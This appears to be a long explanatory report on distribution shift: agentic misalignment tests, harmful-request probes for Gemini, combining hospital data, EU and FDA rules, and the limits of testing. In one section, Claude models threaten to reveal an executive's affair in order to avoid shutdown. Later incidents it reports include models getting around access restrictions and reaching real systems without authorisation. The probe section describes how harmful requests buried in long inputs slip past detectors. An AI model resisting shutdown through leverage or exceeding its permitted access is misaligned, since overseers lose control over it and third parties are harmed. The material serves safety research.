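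Neither study directly compared reweighting with collecting new comparisons. New comparisons cost more, but they can cover kinds of answer missing from the reward model's training data. Both studies also use a large reward model as the judge, so if a policy drifts towards answers that the judge also overrates, the experiment counts this as an improvement. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as labeller and judge, and the win rate still rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The improvement is therefore less likely to be due to a quirk of one judge, but the test does not show what people would have preferred.

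### From chatbot to agent

A product change can introduce new kinds of input all at once. When companies began using language models as agents, which call software tools to carry out tasks, the models had to make decisions that rarely came up in chat.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported tests of such decisions in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email reads that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. At the time of the original tests, Anthropic had found no such behaviour in real use.

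In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same research, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour largely to a gap in Claude 4's alignment training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat. The researchers think that in the new setting, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction.

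Several results support this explanation. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved more when the AI had a different name, which suggests that the alignment training was partly tied to the character called Claude. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its alignment training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off, as one would expect if the training neither caused the problem nor generalised well enough to fix it.

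Kutasov and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of test scenario: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They first wrote very similar scenarios for training and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the model did not misbehave. Training on these transcripts only lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%.

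The answers in those transcripts were often correct but gave little explanation. The team therefore generated new answers by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be open and to respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The new answers discussed why the harmful option was wrong. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on 85 million tokens of such data lowered it to about 1%.

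The team also wrote a quite different dataset, in which a user faces the ethical problem and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act on more of the network without waiting for human approval. Claude declines to recommend a threshold, explains the risks and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

| Additional training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test scenarios |
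|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with better reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Near-copies with better reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data had the same effect on test results as about 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader automated audit of Claude's behaviour.

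The quality of the answers accounts for much of this result. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The team does not describe a similar rewriting step for the near-copies, so the comparison with 85 million tokens does not isolate the effect of how closely the training situations resemble the test. It does show that a small set of carefully written examples can work well even when none resembles the test.

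It also complicates the original diagnosis. Claude 4's alignment training lacked tools, but the advice data also consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and training on it nearly eliminated the problem. The older training may have lacked careful reasoning about ethical conflicts as much as it lacked agentic tasks. Tools may still make some difference. In another experiment, the team added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chats containing harmful requests. Models trained on these chats improved somewhat faster on the test scenarios, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Either addition could have caused the improvement, because the team made both together.

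### Training on the test

Training on the near-copies could lower the measured rate of misbehaviour almost to zero, but it did not improve the results of the broader audit, and Kutasov and colleagues warn against relying on it. The blackmail scenarios were meant to reveal a general weakness in how Claude handles temptation and conflict. Once Claude has trained on thousands of similar scenarios, a good score may only mean that it has learned how to behave in them. The developer has then lost a useful test, and most of the weakness remains.

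In the earlier formula for the overall failure rate, this training lowers r_in and may leave r_out unchanged. The blackmail test originally measured failures outside the training data, which contained nothing like it. After near-copies of the test were added to that data, it measured failures inside the training data instead.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the near-copies, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the near-copies. The two models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. Anthropic also reports that Haiku 4.5 and every Claude model since have had perfect scores on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on the near-copies, so its score means little. The later models' scores are better evidence, but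 only about scenarios of this kind.

Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one particular jailbreak, where the test covers nearly everything the developer wants to fix. For a broader weakness, a developer needs to keep at least one test out of the training data. Replaying real traffic through a new model before its release can help, but chat traffic contains few examples of what an agent will face.

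Later incidents involved situations that the blackmail scenarios did not cover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic found that the effects were minimal. These cases show that a perfect score on one set of scenarios guarantees little about others. They do not show that the earlier repair failed, because it concerned a different kind of decision.

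Even the developer's description of a setting can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. As a result, attacks that would have been harmless in the intended setting reached real targets. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

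### Probes that trained on short inputs

The team behind Google's Gemini models deliberately left an expected kind of input out of the training data for its detector of requests for help with cyberattacks, because including it would have cost too much. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes a text. A separate language model could check every request, but this might double the cost of running the service. A probe costs very little because the main model has already calculated the activations.

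Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, such as an entire codebase. Each token has its own list of activations, so a training set of long inputs was too large for the memory of the team's processors. Moving the data in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The team also wanted to try many designs, including about 2,500 from an automated search, and the extra cost would have applied to each. They therefore trained on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and hoped to find a design that would also work on long inputs.

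They did test the probes on long inputs. For the attacks, they put a harmful request at the beginning or end of a large body of code, or just before its last part. The table shows the errors of five versions.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
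| Attention in training, highest-scoring tokens in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention over all tokens, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The probes' miss rates on short attacks range only from about 8% to 14%, and a reader couldn't tell from them that two of the probes would miss nearly every long attack. The team's summary score also hides much of the difference, because it weights false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. On that score, the attention probe had an error of 3.53% and the version with windows had 2.64%.

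The designs differ in how they combine the evidence from separate tokens. The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. A 100-token harmful request makes up a tenth of a 1,000-token input but only about a nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token input, where the surrounding code determines the result.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. This delays the problem without removing it, because the weights always add up to one. Suppose each of the 100 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight when there are 900 ordinary tokens, but only 10% when there are 900,000.

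A probe can avoid this dilution by using only the highest-scoring tokens, which stand out equally well in an input of any length. But longer inputs then have more chances to cause a false alarm. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger an alarm, and the tokens are independent, a harmless input of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. The probe in the third row of the table had this problem.

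The team chose a compromise that slides a window of ten tokens along the input, calculates the attention-weighted average within each window, and takes the highest result. Harmless code elsewhere cannot dilute the score of a harmful window, and one odd token is less likely to cause an alarm because its neighbours count too. With this change, a probe trained on short inputs did nearly as well on long ones as a probe trained on long inputs.

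The last row of the table shows that the original attention probe could also have learned the task from suitable data, so a developer could have fixed the problem with either a better design or long training examples. Training on long examples takes a lot of compute mainly during the search for a design. It may be worth choosing the design on short inputs and training only the final probe on both short and long ones, although the measured differences between the best probes were too small to show that this would help.

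Attacks that build up gradually over a conversation were a separate problem that neither repair solved. The attention probe missed 36% of these attacks. Training on long inputs lowered the miss rate to 29%, and the windows lowered it to 26%. The training data contained only 41 such attacks, and Kramár and colleagues did not test how much a larger set would have helped. They conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to work across different kinds of input. Their results show this most clearly for length, where they tested each repair separately.

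The team also ran a more conventional test, comparing the probes on public datasets for tasks such as recognising news topics, where the training and test examples came from the same distribution. The plain attention probe was among the best on these datasets, slightly ahead of the version with windows. A developer who chose a design on such data would have had no reason to pick the one that worked on long inputs.

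### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

The team also combined its probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model that read requests and judged whether they were harmful. This arrangement, called a cascade, uses two thresholds. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Flash decides the cases in between.

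Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade that passed about 8% of requests to Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, presumably while passing on fewer requests. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best systems is uncertain, but the saving would matter even if the cascade were only as accurate as Flash. Google has since put such probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

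The larger model was trained on many kinds of text that were not in the probe's training data, but size and general training do not guarantee good results on long inputs. Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and cheaper language model, missed 55%.

A cascade also depends on the probe giving intermediate scores to inputs it is likely to misclassify. If the probe gives a long attack the same low score as an ordinary request, the system accepts the attack without sending it to Flash. Widening the band between the thresholds would send more requests to Flash, but a developer who sets the thresholds using short inputs cannot tell how wide the band should be for long ones.

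## Training for the population a model will serve

A hospital that wants a model suited to its own patients rarely has enough records to train one, so developers often add records from other hospitals. The added records can make the model worse, even when it will also serve those hospitals and the records exactly match part of its deployment distribution.

### Adding a second hospital's X-rays

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined four public collections of chest X-rays and treated each as a hospital. After preparation, MIMIC had about 243,000 images, CheXpert 192,000, NIH 113,000 and PadChest 100,000. The team trained neural networks to recognise one of nine labels: seven conditions such as pneumonia, "any of these seven", and "no finding".

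For each label, they trained one model on images from a single hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second one. They tested both models on new images from both hospitals, divided into four groups: people with and without the condition at each hospital. Each model's score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst. There were nine labels and twelve ways to choose the first and second hospitals, which made 108 comparisons.

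In 47 of the comparisons, or 43%, adding the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy. If the extra images had made no difference, chance variation would have lowered it about half the time, so the result does not mean that most additions were harmful. It is still surprising, because the added images came from a hospital that was also in the test. When the team randomly removed images until the combined training set was no larger than the original, the worst group's accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons, so some of the benefit of adding a second hospital came from having more images.

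Adding data from another hospital nearly always helped models recognise an enlarged heart, but it seldom helped with pneumonia and often did considerable harm. Pneumonia was also harder to detect, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16% compared with 36% for an enlarged heart. For most conditions, adding data gave worse results when the condition was less common at the added hospital than at the original one.

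### How the hospital becomes a shortcut to the diagnosis

Compton and colleagues attribute most of the harm to differences in how common each condition is. Oedema, a build-up of fluid, appears in 26.01% of the CheXpert images but 1.23% of the PadChest images. A model trained on both can improve its predictions by identifying which hospital an image came from.

As an example using these two rates, suppose an invented sign of oedema is visible in 80% of X-rays with oedema and 10% of those without, at both hospitals. Suppose also that a model reports oedema when it estimates a probability above 50%. A model trained only on CheXpert learns that a patient with the sign has a 74% chance of oedema, so it reports oedema whenever it sees the sign. A model trained on equal numbers of images from both hospitals can learn that the chance is 74% at CheXpert and 9% at PadChest, in which case it never reports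 oedema at PadChest.

| Group | Images | Correct, trained on CheXpert alone | Correct, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, oedema | 2,601 | 80% | 80% |
| CheXpert, no oedema | 7,399 | 90% | 90% |
| PadChest, oedema | 123 | 80% | 0% |
| PadChest, no oedema | 9,877 | 90% | 100% |
| All | 20,000 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

The second model is more accurate overall but misses every case of oedema at PadChest. This may be why earlier research on one pair of hospitals, which Compton and colleagues discuss, found that combined training raised average accuracy.

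The model's probabilities in this example are correct. The misses come from applying the same 50% cut-off at both hospitals. A 5% cut-off at PadChest would restore the 80% detection rate. But the model's estimate also depends on factors unrelated to the patient's lungs. If PadChest bought a scanner whose images resembled CheXpert's, the model would report oedema in a tenth of PadChest's healthy patients.

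A real model can also have a problem that a new cut-off would not fix. If the hospital is easy to recognise and the disease is hard to see, the model may learn a lot about the hospital and little about the disease. Compton and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the poor results on pneumonia, though they did not test it separately.

Networks can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. The team trained networks to identify an image's source from a small patch at its centre. From an 8-by-8-pixel patch, a network could distinguish MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time. It identified the exact hospital 73% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

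The disease models had also picked up this information. Using only the numbers in a model's second-to-last layer, a simple classifier could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals that were not in the model's training data. The same numbers gave only 70% to 80% accuracy on the disease. However, the classifier could also tell hospitals apart using models trained on one hospital, which could not have learned that disease was more common at another, so the result shows that the shortcut was available to the models but doesn't show that they used it.

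The changes in each group are better evidence that a model uses the shortcut. A model that relies on the shortcut should improve on patients with the disease at the high-rate hospital and on patients without it at the low-rate hospital, and get worse on everyone else. This happened in 37 of the 47 comparisons in which the worst group lost accuracy. In 44 of the 47, the worst group was one that the shortcut would misclassify, but this is weaker evidence because the same was true in 48 of the 61 comparisons in which extra data helped.

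This complicates the earlier advice to include a field naming the hospital when hospitals' records conflict, so that a model can learn both answers. The field helps when the right answer differs between hospitals, but if only the frequency of the disease differs, it can make the model more likely to miss the disease where it is rare.

### What balancing repaired

If the shortcut exists because one hospital has more disease, a developer can equalise the rates. Compton and colleagues discarded images without the condition from the hospital where it was less common until the two rates matched. In the oedema example, this would leave 123 PadChest images with oedema and about 350 without. A model trained on the balanced images would again report oedema whenever an image from either hospital showed the sign.

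Balancing raised the worst group's accuracy in 45 of the 47 harmful comparisons. In 33 of the 47, the balanced model also did better than the model trained on one hospital. In the remaining 14, the developer would still have been better off without the second hospital's data.

The drawback of balancing is that it discards data. In the oedema example, it removes more than 9,500 of PadChest's 9,877 images without oedema. Adding the second hospital had helped in 61 comparisons, and balancing lowered the worst group's accuracy in 26 of them. Over all 108 comparisons, training on two hospitals did worse than training on one in 27% of cases with balancing and 43% without it. When every training set had the same number of images, the figures were 16% with balancing and 51% without, so balancing is much more effective if a developer can do it without shrinking the training set.

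The hospital can still matter when a disease is equally common at both hospitals. Suppose an image can look pale because of the scanner or because of fluid in the lungs. A model then has to infer which scanner took the image before it can interpret the paleness, and it may get this wrong. Compton and colleagues cite theoretical work on this problem. In their own results, balancing failed most often for collapsed lung tissue, the condition for which the hospital could be identified least reliably from the models' internal numbers, at 93% instead of 99%.

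The team did not try weighting the images, which would have let it keep every image. But the experiments with cats and dogs showed that the effect of weighting on a large network can fade during training.

### Choosing which hospital to add

Combining intensive-care records from different hospitals causes problems similar to those caused by a scanner's traces. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used the first 24 hours of each patient's records to predict whether the patient would die. They took 1,500 training cases and 400 test cases from each of 12 US hospitals in eICU, a public database. Their main score was the AUC, where 0.5 is chance.

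Adding hospital 443's records to a hospital's own training data raised the AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. At some hospitals, a model trained on another hospital's records did better than one trained on local records. At hospital 73, the AUC was 0.06 higher with a model trained on hospital 199's records. Hospital 73 had a death rate of 1.9%, so its 1,500 training cases would include about 29 deaths. A hospital with more deaths may have given the model more to learn from.

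A developer would like to know in advance which hospitals to add. Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its average confidence as a measure of difference. If it could do no better than guess, the hospitals were similar. They then added either the three most similar or the three least similar hospitals to each of two test hospitals. The results for hospital 199 were:

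| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Hospital 199 alone | 0.842 |
| With the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| With a mixture of all the others | 0.842 |
| With the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

All three additions made the training set larger, but only adding the similar hospitals improved the result. The differences are small, and the measure is a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, its correlation with the change in AUC when a model moved from one hospital to another was −0.30, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with that change, so comparing demographic tables would have helped little in choosing partner hospitals.

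The effect of adding data also depends on the kind of model. When a neural network replaced a simpler statistical model, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved the score at hospital 443. This fits the earlier finding that models with more capacity lose less from training on broad data.

### Gains for some patients and losses for others

Shen and colleagues also looked at the patient group for which the model was least accurate. Hospitals 443 and 199 had the same three most similar hospitals. Adding training data from those three raised the worst group's accuracy at hospital 443 from 58.3% to 83.3%, but lowered it at hospital 199 from 75% to 50%.

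Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the fall at hospital 199. Patient counts in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) support this. Of the hospital's 2,529 patients, 42 were Black, 48 were categorized as "Other" and 3 were Asian. A random test set of 400 patients would include about seven Black patients, so a change in two predictions could shift the measured accuracy for Black patients by almost 30 percentage points.

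Tan and colleagues studied group differences at the same 12 hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another and tested it on 400 from the first. At hospital 458, every addition raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost every addition lowered it for the "Other" group. At hospital 420, additions helped White patients but sometimes considerably reduced accuracy for the Black and "Other" groups. Adding more patients from the test hospital usually helped, but it was seldom the best choice and could also reduce accuracy for a small group.

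The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst source for each group.

| Patients | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Other | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| White | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |

The median changes are all smaller than their margins of error. The best and worst columns exaggerate how much a developer could gain by choosing sources well, because the team identified those sources from the test results, and the best and worst of a dozen noisy results will always be far apart by chance alone.

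Tan and colleagues tested three obvious ways of choosing a data source: the share of patients from the group they wanted to help, the number of such patients, and similarity to the test hospital. With their main model, none of these was significantly related to the change in accuracy for that group. With a neural network, all three were significantly related to it for Black patients, but not for the other groups.

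They had more success with a measure of how often the model predicts the outcome. For any group, let D be the difference between the share of patients for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who actually have it. Then

accuracy ≤ 1 − D.

Sources that reduced D for a group tended to improve the model's accuracy for that group. This is partly arithmetic, since D measures some of the same errors. If 10% of a group dies and the model predicts death for 4%, it must be wrong about at least 6% of the group. To calculate D, a developer also needs to know what happened to a reasonable number of patients in the group, and that information is lacking for a small group.

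Tan and colleagues also tried calibration, adjusting the finished model's probabilities to match the rates observed in a separate set of 200 patients. With the worst choice of source, calibration turned a 3.4-point loss for White patients into a 1.2-point gain, but it increased the loss for the "Other" group from 3.4 to 13.0 points. The 200 patients came from the same mixture as the training data, so most were probably White, and the adjustment would have suited White patients best.

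### How an average hides a small group

An overall score can rise while a small group's results get much worse, because the group has little weight in the average, just as rare outside inputs have little weight in the overall failure rate. At hospital 458, the "Other" group was 132 of 2,456 patients, or about 5.4%. If an update improved accuracy for everyone else by one percentage point, accuracy for the "Other" group could fall by up to 17 points without lowering overall accuracy.

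Reporting each group separately avoids this problem but requires enough patients in each group. A test set of 400 patients at hospital 458 would include about 21 from the "Other" group, so each one would account for almost 5 percentage points of the group's accuracy. The AUC requires even more patients, because it compares those who had the outcome with those who did not. In some of their tests, Tan and colleagues had to leave a group's AUC blank because all its patients had the outcome or none did.

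A developer can collect more test cases from a small group than its share of the population would provide, then give each of them less weight in the overall score. Redwood similarly chose story prompts likely to lead to injuries, but a hospital may have to wait years for patients from the group, or find them elsewhere.

### People missing from the training data

Most of the models above trained on at least some patients from the hospital where they were tested. In *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations*, Wang, Erus and colleagues (2023) instead trained each model on one sex, age group, race or study and tested it on another. The models used brain scans and other information from 20 studies to diagnose Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia and to estimate a person's age.

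| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Result | Result when trained on the tested group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's (AUC) | Men | Women | 0.928 | 0.942 |
| Alzheimer's (AUC) | Over 80 | Under 65 | 0.825 | 0.935 |
| Age (average error) | Asian people | White people | 6.2 years | 4.0 years |
| Age (average error) | CARDIA study | WHIMS study | 15.9 years | 2.7 years |

The Alzheimer's results come from neural networks, and the age results come from combinations of several models. Leaving out women had a small effect, while leaving out younger people had a large one. This matches the team's measure of how much the groups' data differed, which was 0.17 between men and women and 0.42 between the youngest and oldest groups.

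The last row shows a model applied only to people older than anyone in its training data. The people in CARDIA were 42 to 61 years old, and the women in WHIMS were 64 to 79. A decision-tree model of the kind the team included predicts an average of ages in its training data, so it cannot return an age above 61, however many CARDIA participants it is trained on.

Small training groups make other results harder to interpret. A neural network trained to diagnose Alzheimer's disease in Asian people had an AUC of 0.365 on White people, worse than guessing, while a combination of models scored 0.793. But the data included only about 28 Asian people, and a model trained on so few would probably do badly on anyone. When models were tested on Asian people, training on other people was not significantly worse than training on Asian people alone. Restricting training data to a very small group can therefore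 cause a net loss of useful information.

### Adapting with a few local cases

Wang and colleagues then added a tenth of the missing group to the training data. They minimised

(1 − α) × average loss on the original group + α × average loss on the new group,

where α sets the influence of the new cases. With 1,000 original cases and 30 new ones, α = 0.5 would give the two sets equal influence, so each new case would count about 33 times as much as an original one. If the groups are similar, a smaller α makes better use of the large set. The team chose α by testing several values on data held back from training.

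A tenth of a group could be very few people. One Alzheimer's model was trained on an original group aged 70 to 75 plus about 42 people aged 65 to 70. On the younger group, it had an AUC of 0.971, compared with 0.924 for a model trained on all the available training data from that group, some 340 people. The model trained on both groups did better because it had more people to learn from and enough younger people to adjust to the difference between the groups.

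For age estimates, adding a tenth of the new study to the training data brought the average error below 8 years for every pair of studies, including the pair where it had been 15.9 years. But adding local cases did not significantly change the Alzheimer's score for several groups, and the score for women fell slightly. Using a fifth of the group instead of a tenth made no significant difference to the diagnoses. None of the eight more elaborate adaptation methods tested was significantly better than training on the original group alone.

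These are favourable conditions for adaptation. The people were research participants, the team processed all the scans in the same way, and about half of the participants in the Alzheimer's data had the disease. The disease is far less common among the people a clinic examines, so 42 local patients might include only a handful of cases. The method also requires knowing which group a patient belongs to and having confirmed diagnoses for some of that group's members. It can therefore help only with groups that the developer expects to serve.

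### How outside patients arrive

Referral can also cause a spectrum effect by changing who reaches a hospital, and how ill they are, even when the surrounding population stays the same. In the schizophrenia data, Wang and colleagues' models did unusually well on participants from China. The team suggests that people there tend to go to hospital later, when their illness is more severe and so easier to recognise. A model developed on such patients might look excellent but miss milder cases at a clinic that sees people earlier.

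Migration can greatly increase a small group's share of a hospital's patients. In Tan and colleagues' data, 41 of the 2,762 patients at hospital 338 were Black, compared with 1,352 of 2,580 at hospital 443. A training set of 1,500 patients from hospital 338 would include about 22 Black patients. They are inside the support of the training distribution, but there are too few for the model to learn much that is specific to them. If their share of patients rose from 1.5% to 15%, the number of errors among them would rise tenfold with no change in the model's error rate for any group.

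Doctors may also use a model for a purpose its developer did not plan. Wang and colleagues tested such a use. They took models trained to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people and used them to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within three years. The training data included no one with mild cognitive impairment, which is an intermediate condition. Among women, the models separated those who worsened from those who remained stable with an AUC of 0.80, so they were still useful, though less accurate than in their original task.

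The researchers used known outcomes for a fifth of the people with mild impairment to work out how to interpret the models' scores. A doctor who applied the original cut-off would have had no such check. The model would still return a probability of Alzheimer's disease, and the doctor could not tell from that number that it came from a different kind of patient.

### What the European Union requires

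The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, including many in regulated products such as medical devices. The current text of *Article 10* on the European Commission's website requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Where applicable, the data must have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system is intended to be used. The data must also reflect the particular geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting, as far as that purpose requires.

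Training for the population a model will serve makes that population the standard, rather than the sample the developer happens to have. For example, patients who recently moved from abroad may be missing from a hospital system's training data even though the system is meant to serve them. The developer has to look for such gaps and consider how to address them.

Several datasets can meet the standard together even if none meets it alone. A developer could therefore combine data from two hospitals, as Compton and colleagues did, to get a suitable mix of patients, and by doing so introduce a link between hospital and disease. The Act separately requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Checking for this link would fit that requirement, though the article does not mention such a check.

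The rule on the European Commission's *Article 42* page favours restriction more directly. Authorities presume that a system meets the requirement to take account of its intended setting if its developer trained and tested it on data that reflect that setting. The presumption does not cover the separate requirement for representative data.

These obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as certain systems for hiring. Systems on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit some requirements where existing product law gives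 equivalent protection, so the rules for medical devices could still change.

Article 9 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate a system's risks both in its intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. "Misuse" is broader here than in ordinary speech. Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* defines it as any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If doctors are likely to try a model intended for adults on teenagers, the developer has to consider the risks of that use.

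But the developer does not have to train the model on data from teenagers. Recital 65, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that addressing foreseeable misuse should not require additional training, though it encourages developers to consider such training. Testing the model on some teenagers would be a sensible way to evaluate the risk, but neither Article 9's duty to evaluate nor Article 10's rules on data specifically requires it.

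### What the US regulator recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices for a stated intended use. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) offers nonbinding recommendations to companies that want to sell devices containing AI. The guidance was still a draft in March 2026, and the FDA has listed the final version among the lower-priority items on its guidance agenda.

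*AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the guidance as encouraging companies to check performance and safety across representative populations, address bias early and monitor devices after sale. Unlike any test before sale, monitoring could reveal a change in the patients a device serves.

Machine-learning developers often use "validation" for the data with which they tune a model. According to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, the FDA uses it for confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. Successful validation in the FDA's sense supports claims about a device's intended patients, but it would not establish how the device performs on anyone else.

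FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final but not binding, explains how a company can get planned changes to a device approved in advance. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, such a plan can include improving performance for a defined group of patients, so a company could arrange to retrain its model as it collects more cases from a group that was scarce at first. But the changes must stay within the device's intended use. If the original approval covered only adults, the company would need a new submission to extend the model to children.

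## What tests on expected use can and cannot find

When a company or regulator decides whether a model is safe enough for its intended use, most of the evidence usually comes from tests on a sample of expected cases. A large sample can reveal rare failures, but only on the kinds of input it contains.

### How much a clean test proves

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This upper bound is 0.3% after 1,000 tests and 0.003% after 100,000. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic to show that a chatbot misbehaviour with a true rate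 of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations. A developer would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the upper bound down to one in a million.

A test counts towards n only if it could have revealed the failure. Redwood's 100,033-snippet test included 2,447 injuries, so even a perfect score would only have shown that the filter's false negative rate was below about 0.12%. Near-duplicate tests add little. If a developer writes ten versions of each of 1,000 questions, and the model always gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, the 10,000 tests count as only 1,000. If the person or program checking the answers catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

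The bound also applies only to the distribution that supplied the tests. A kind of input that occurs once in a million has about a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 tests, since (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 0.905. The model could fail on every such input without violating the bound, because these failures would add only one in a million to the overall rate. If it does, and the developer adds a feature that makes these inputs a thousand times as common, they will cause one failure in every 1,000 inputs, more than 30 times the bound. Repeating the test on the old mix of inputs would probably give another clean result.

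### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out score. These models may behave differently in deployment, and arbitrary details of the training determine which one the developer gets.

They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns: β, the number of people an infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so one can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2. Both pairs fit the early weeks equally well, and holding back some of those weeks as a test would not distinguish them. But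 at the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is infected under the first pair, compared with less than 5% under the second.

Large neural networks have the same problem. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. It also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier trained on more data, which differed only in the random choices and starting values used in the last stage of training. It tested all the copies on altered photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

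| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The lower averages are an ordinary effect of distribution shift, but the variation between copies shows underspecification. The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Among 50 copies, a standard deviation of 2.4 points typically means a gap of about 11 points between the best and the worst. Choosing the copy with the highest score on ordinary images would not have helped, since that score had no clear relation to accuracy on the altered images. BiT was much more accurate, but its copies varied more than the ResNet-50 copies on images with altered contrast, so a larger model and more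 data did not remove the problem.

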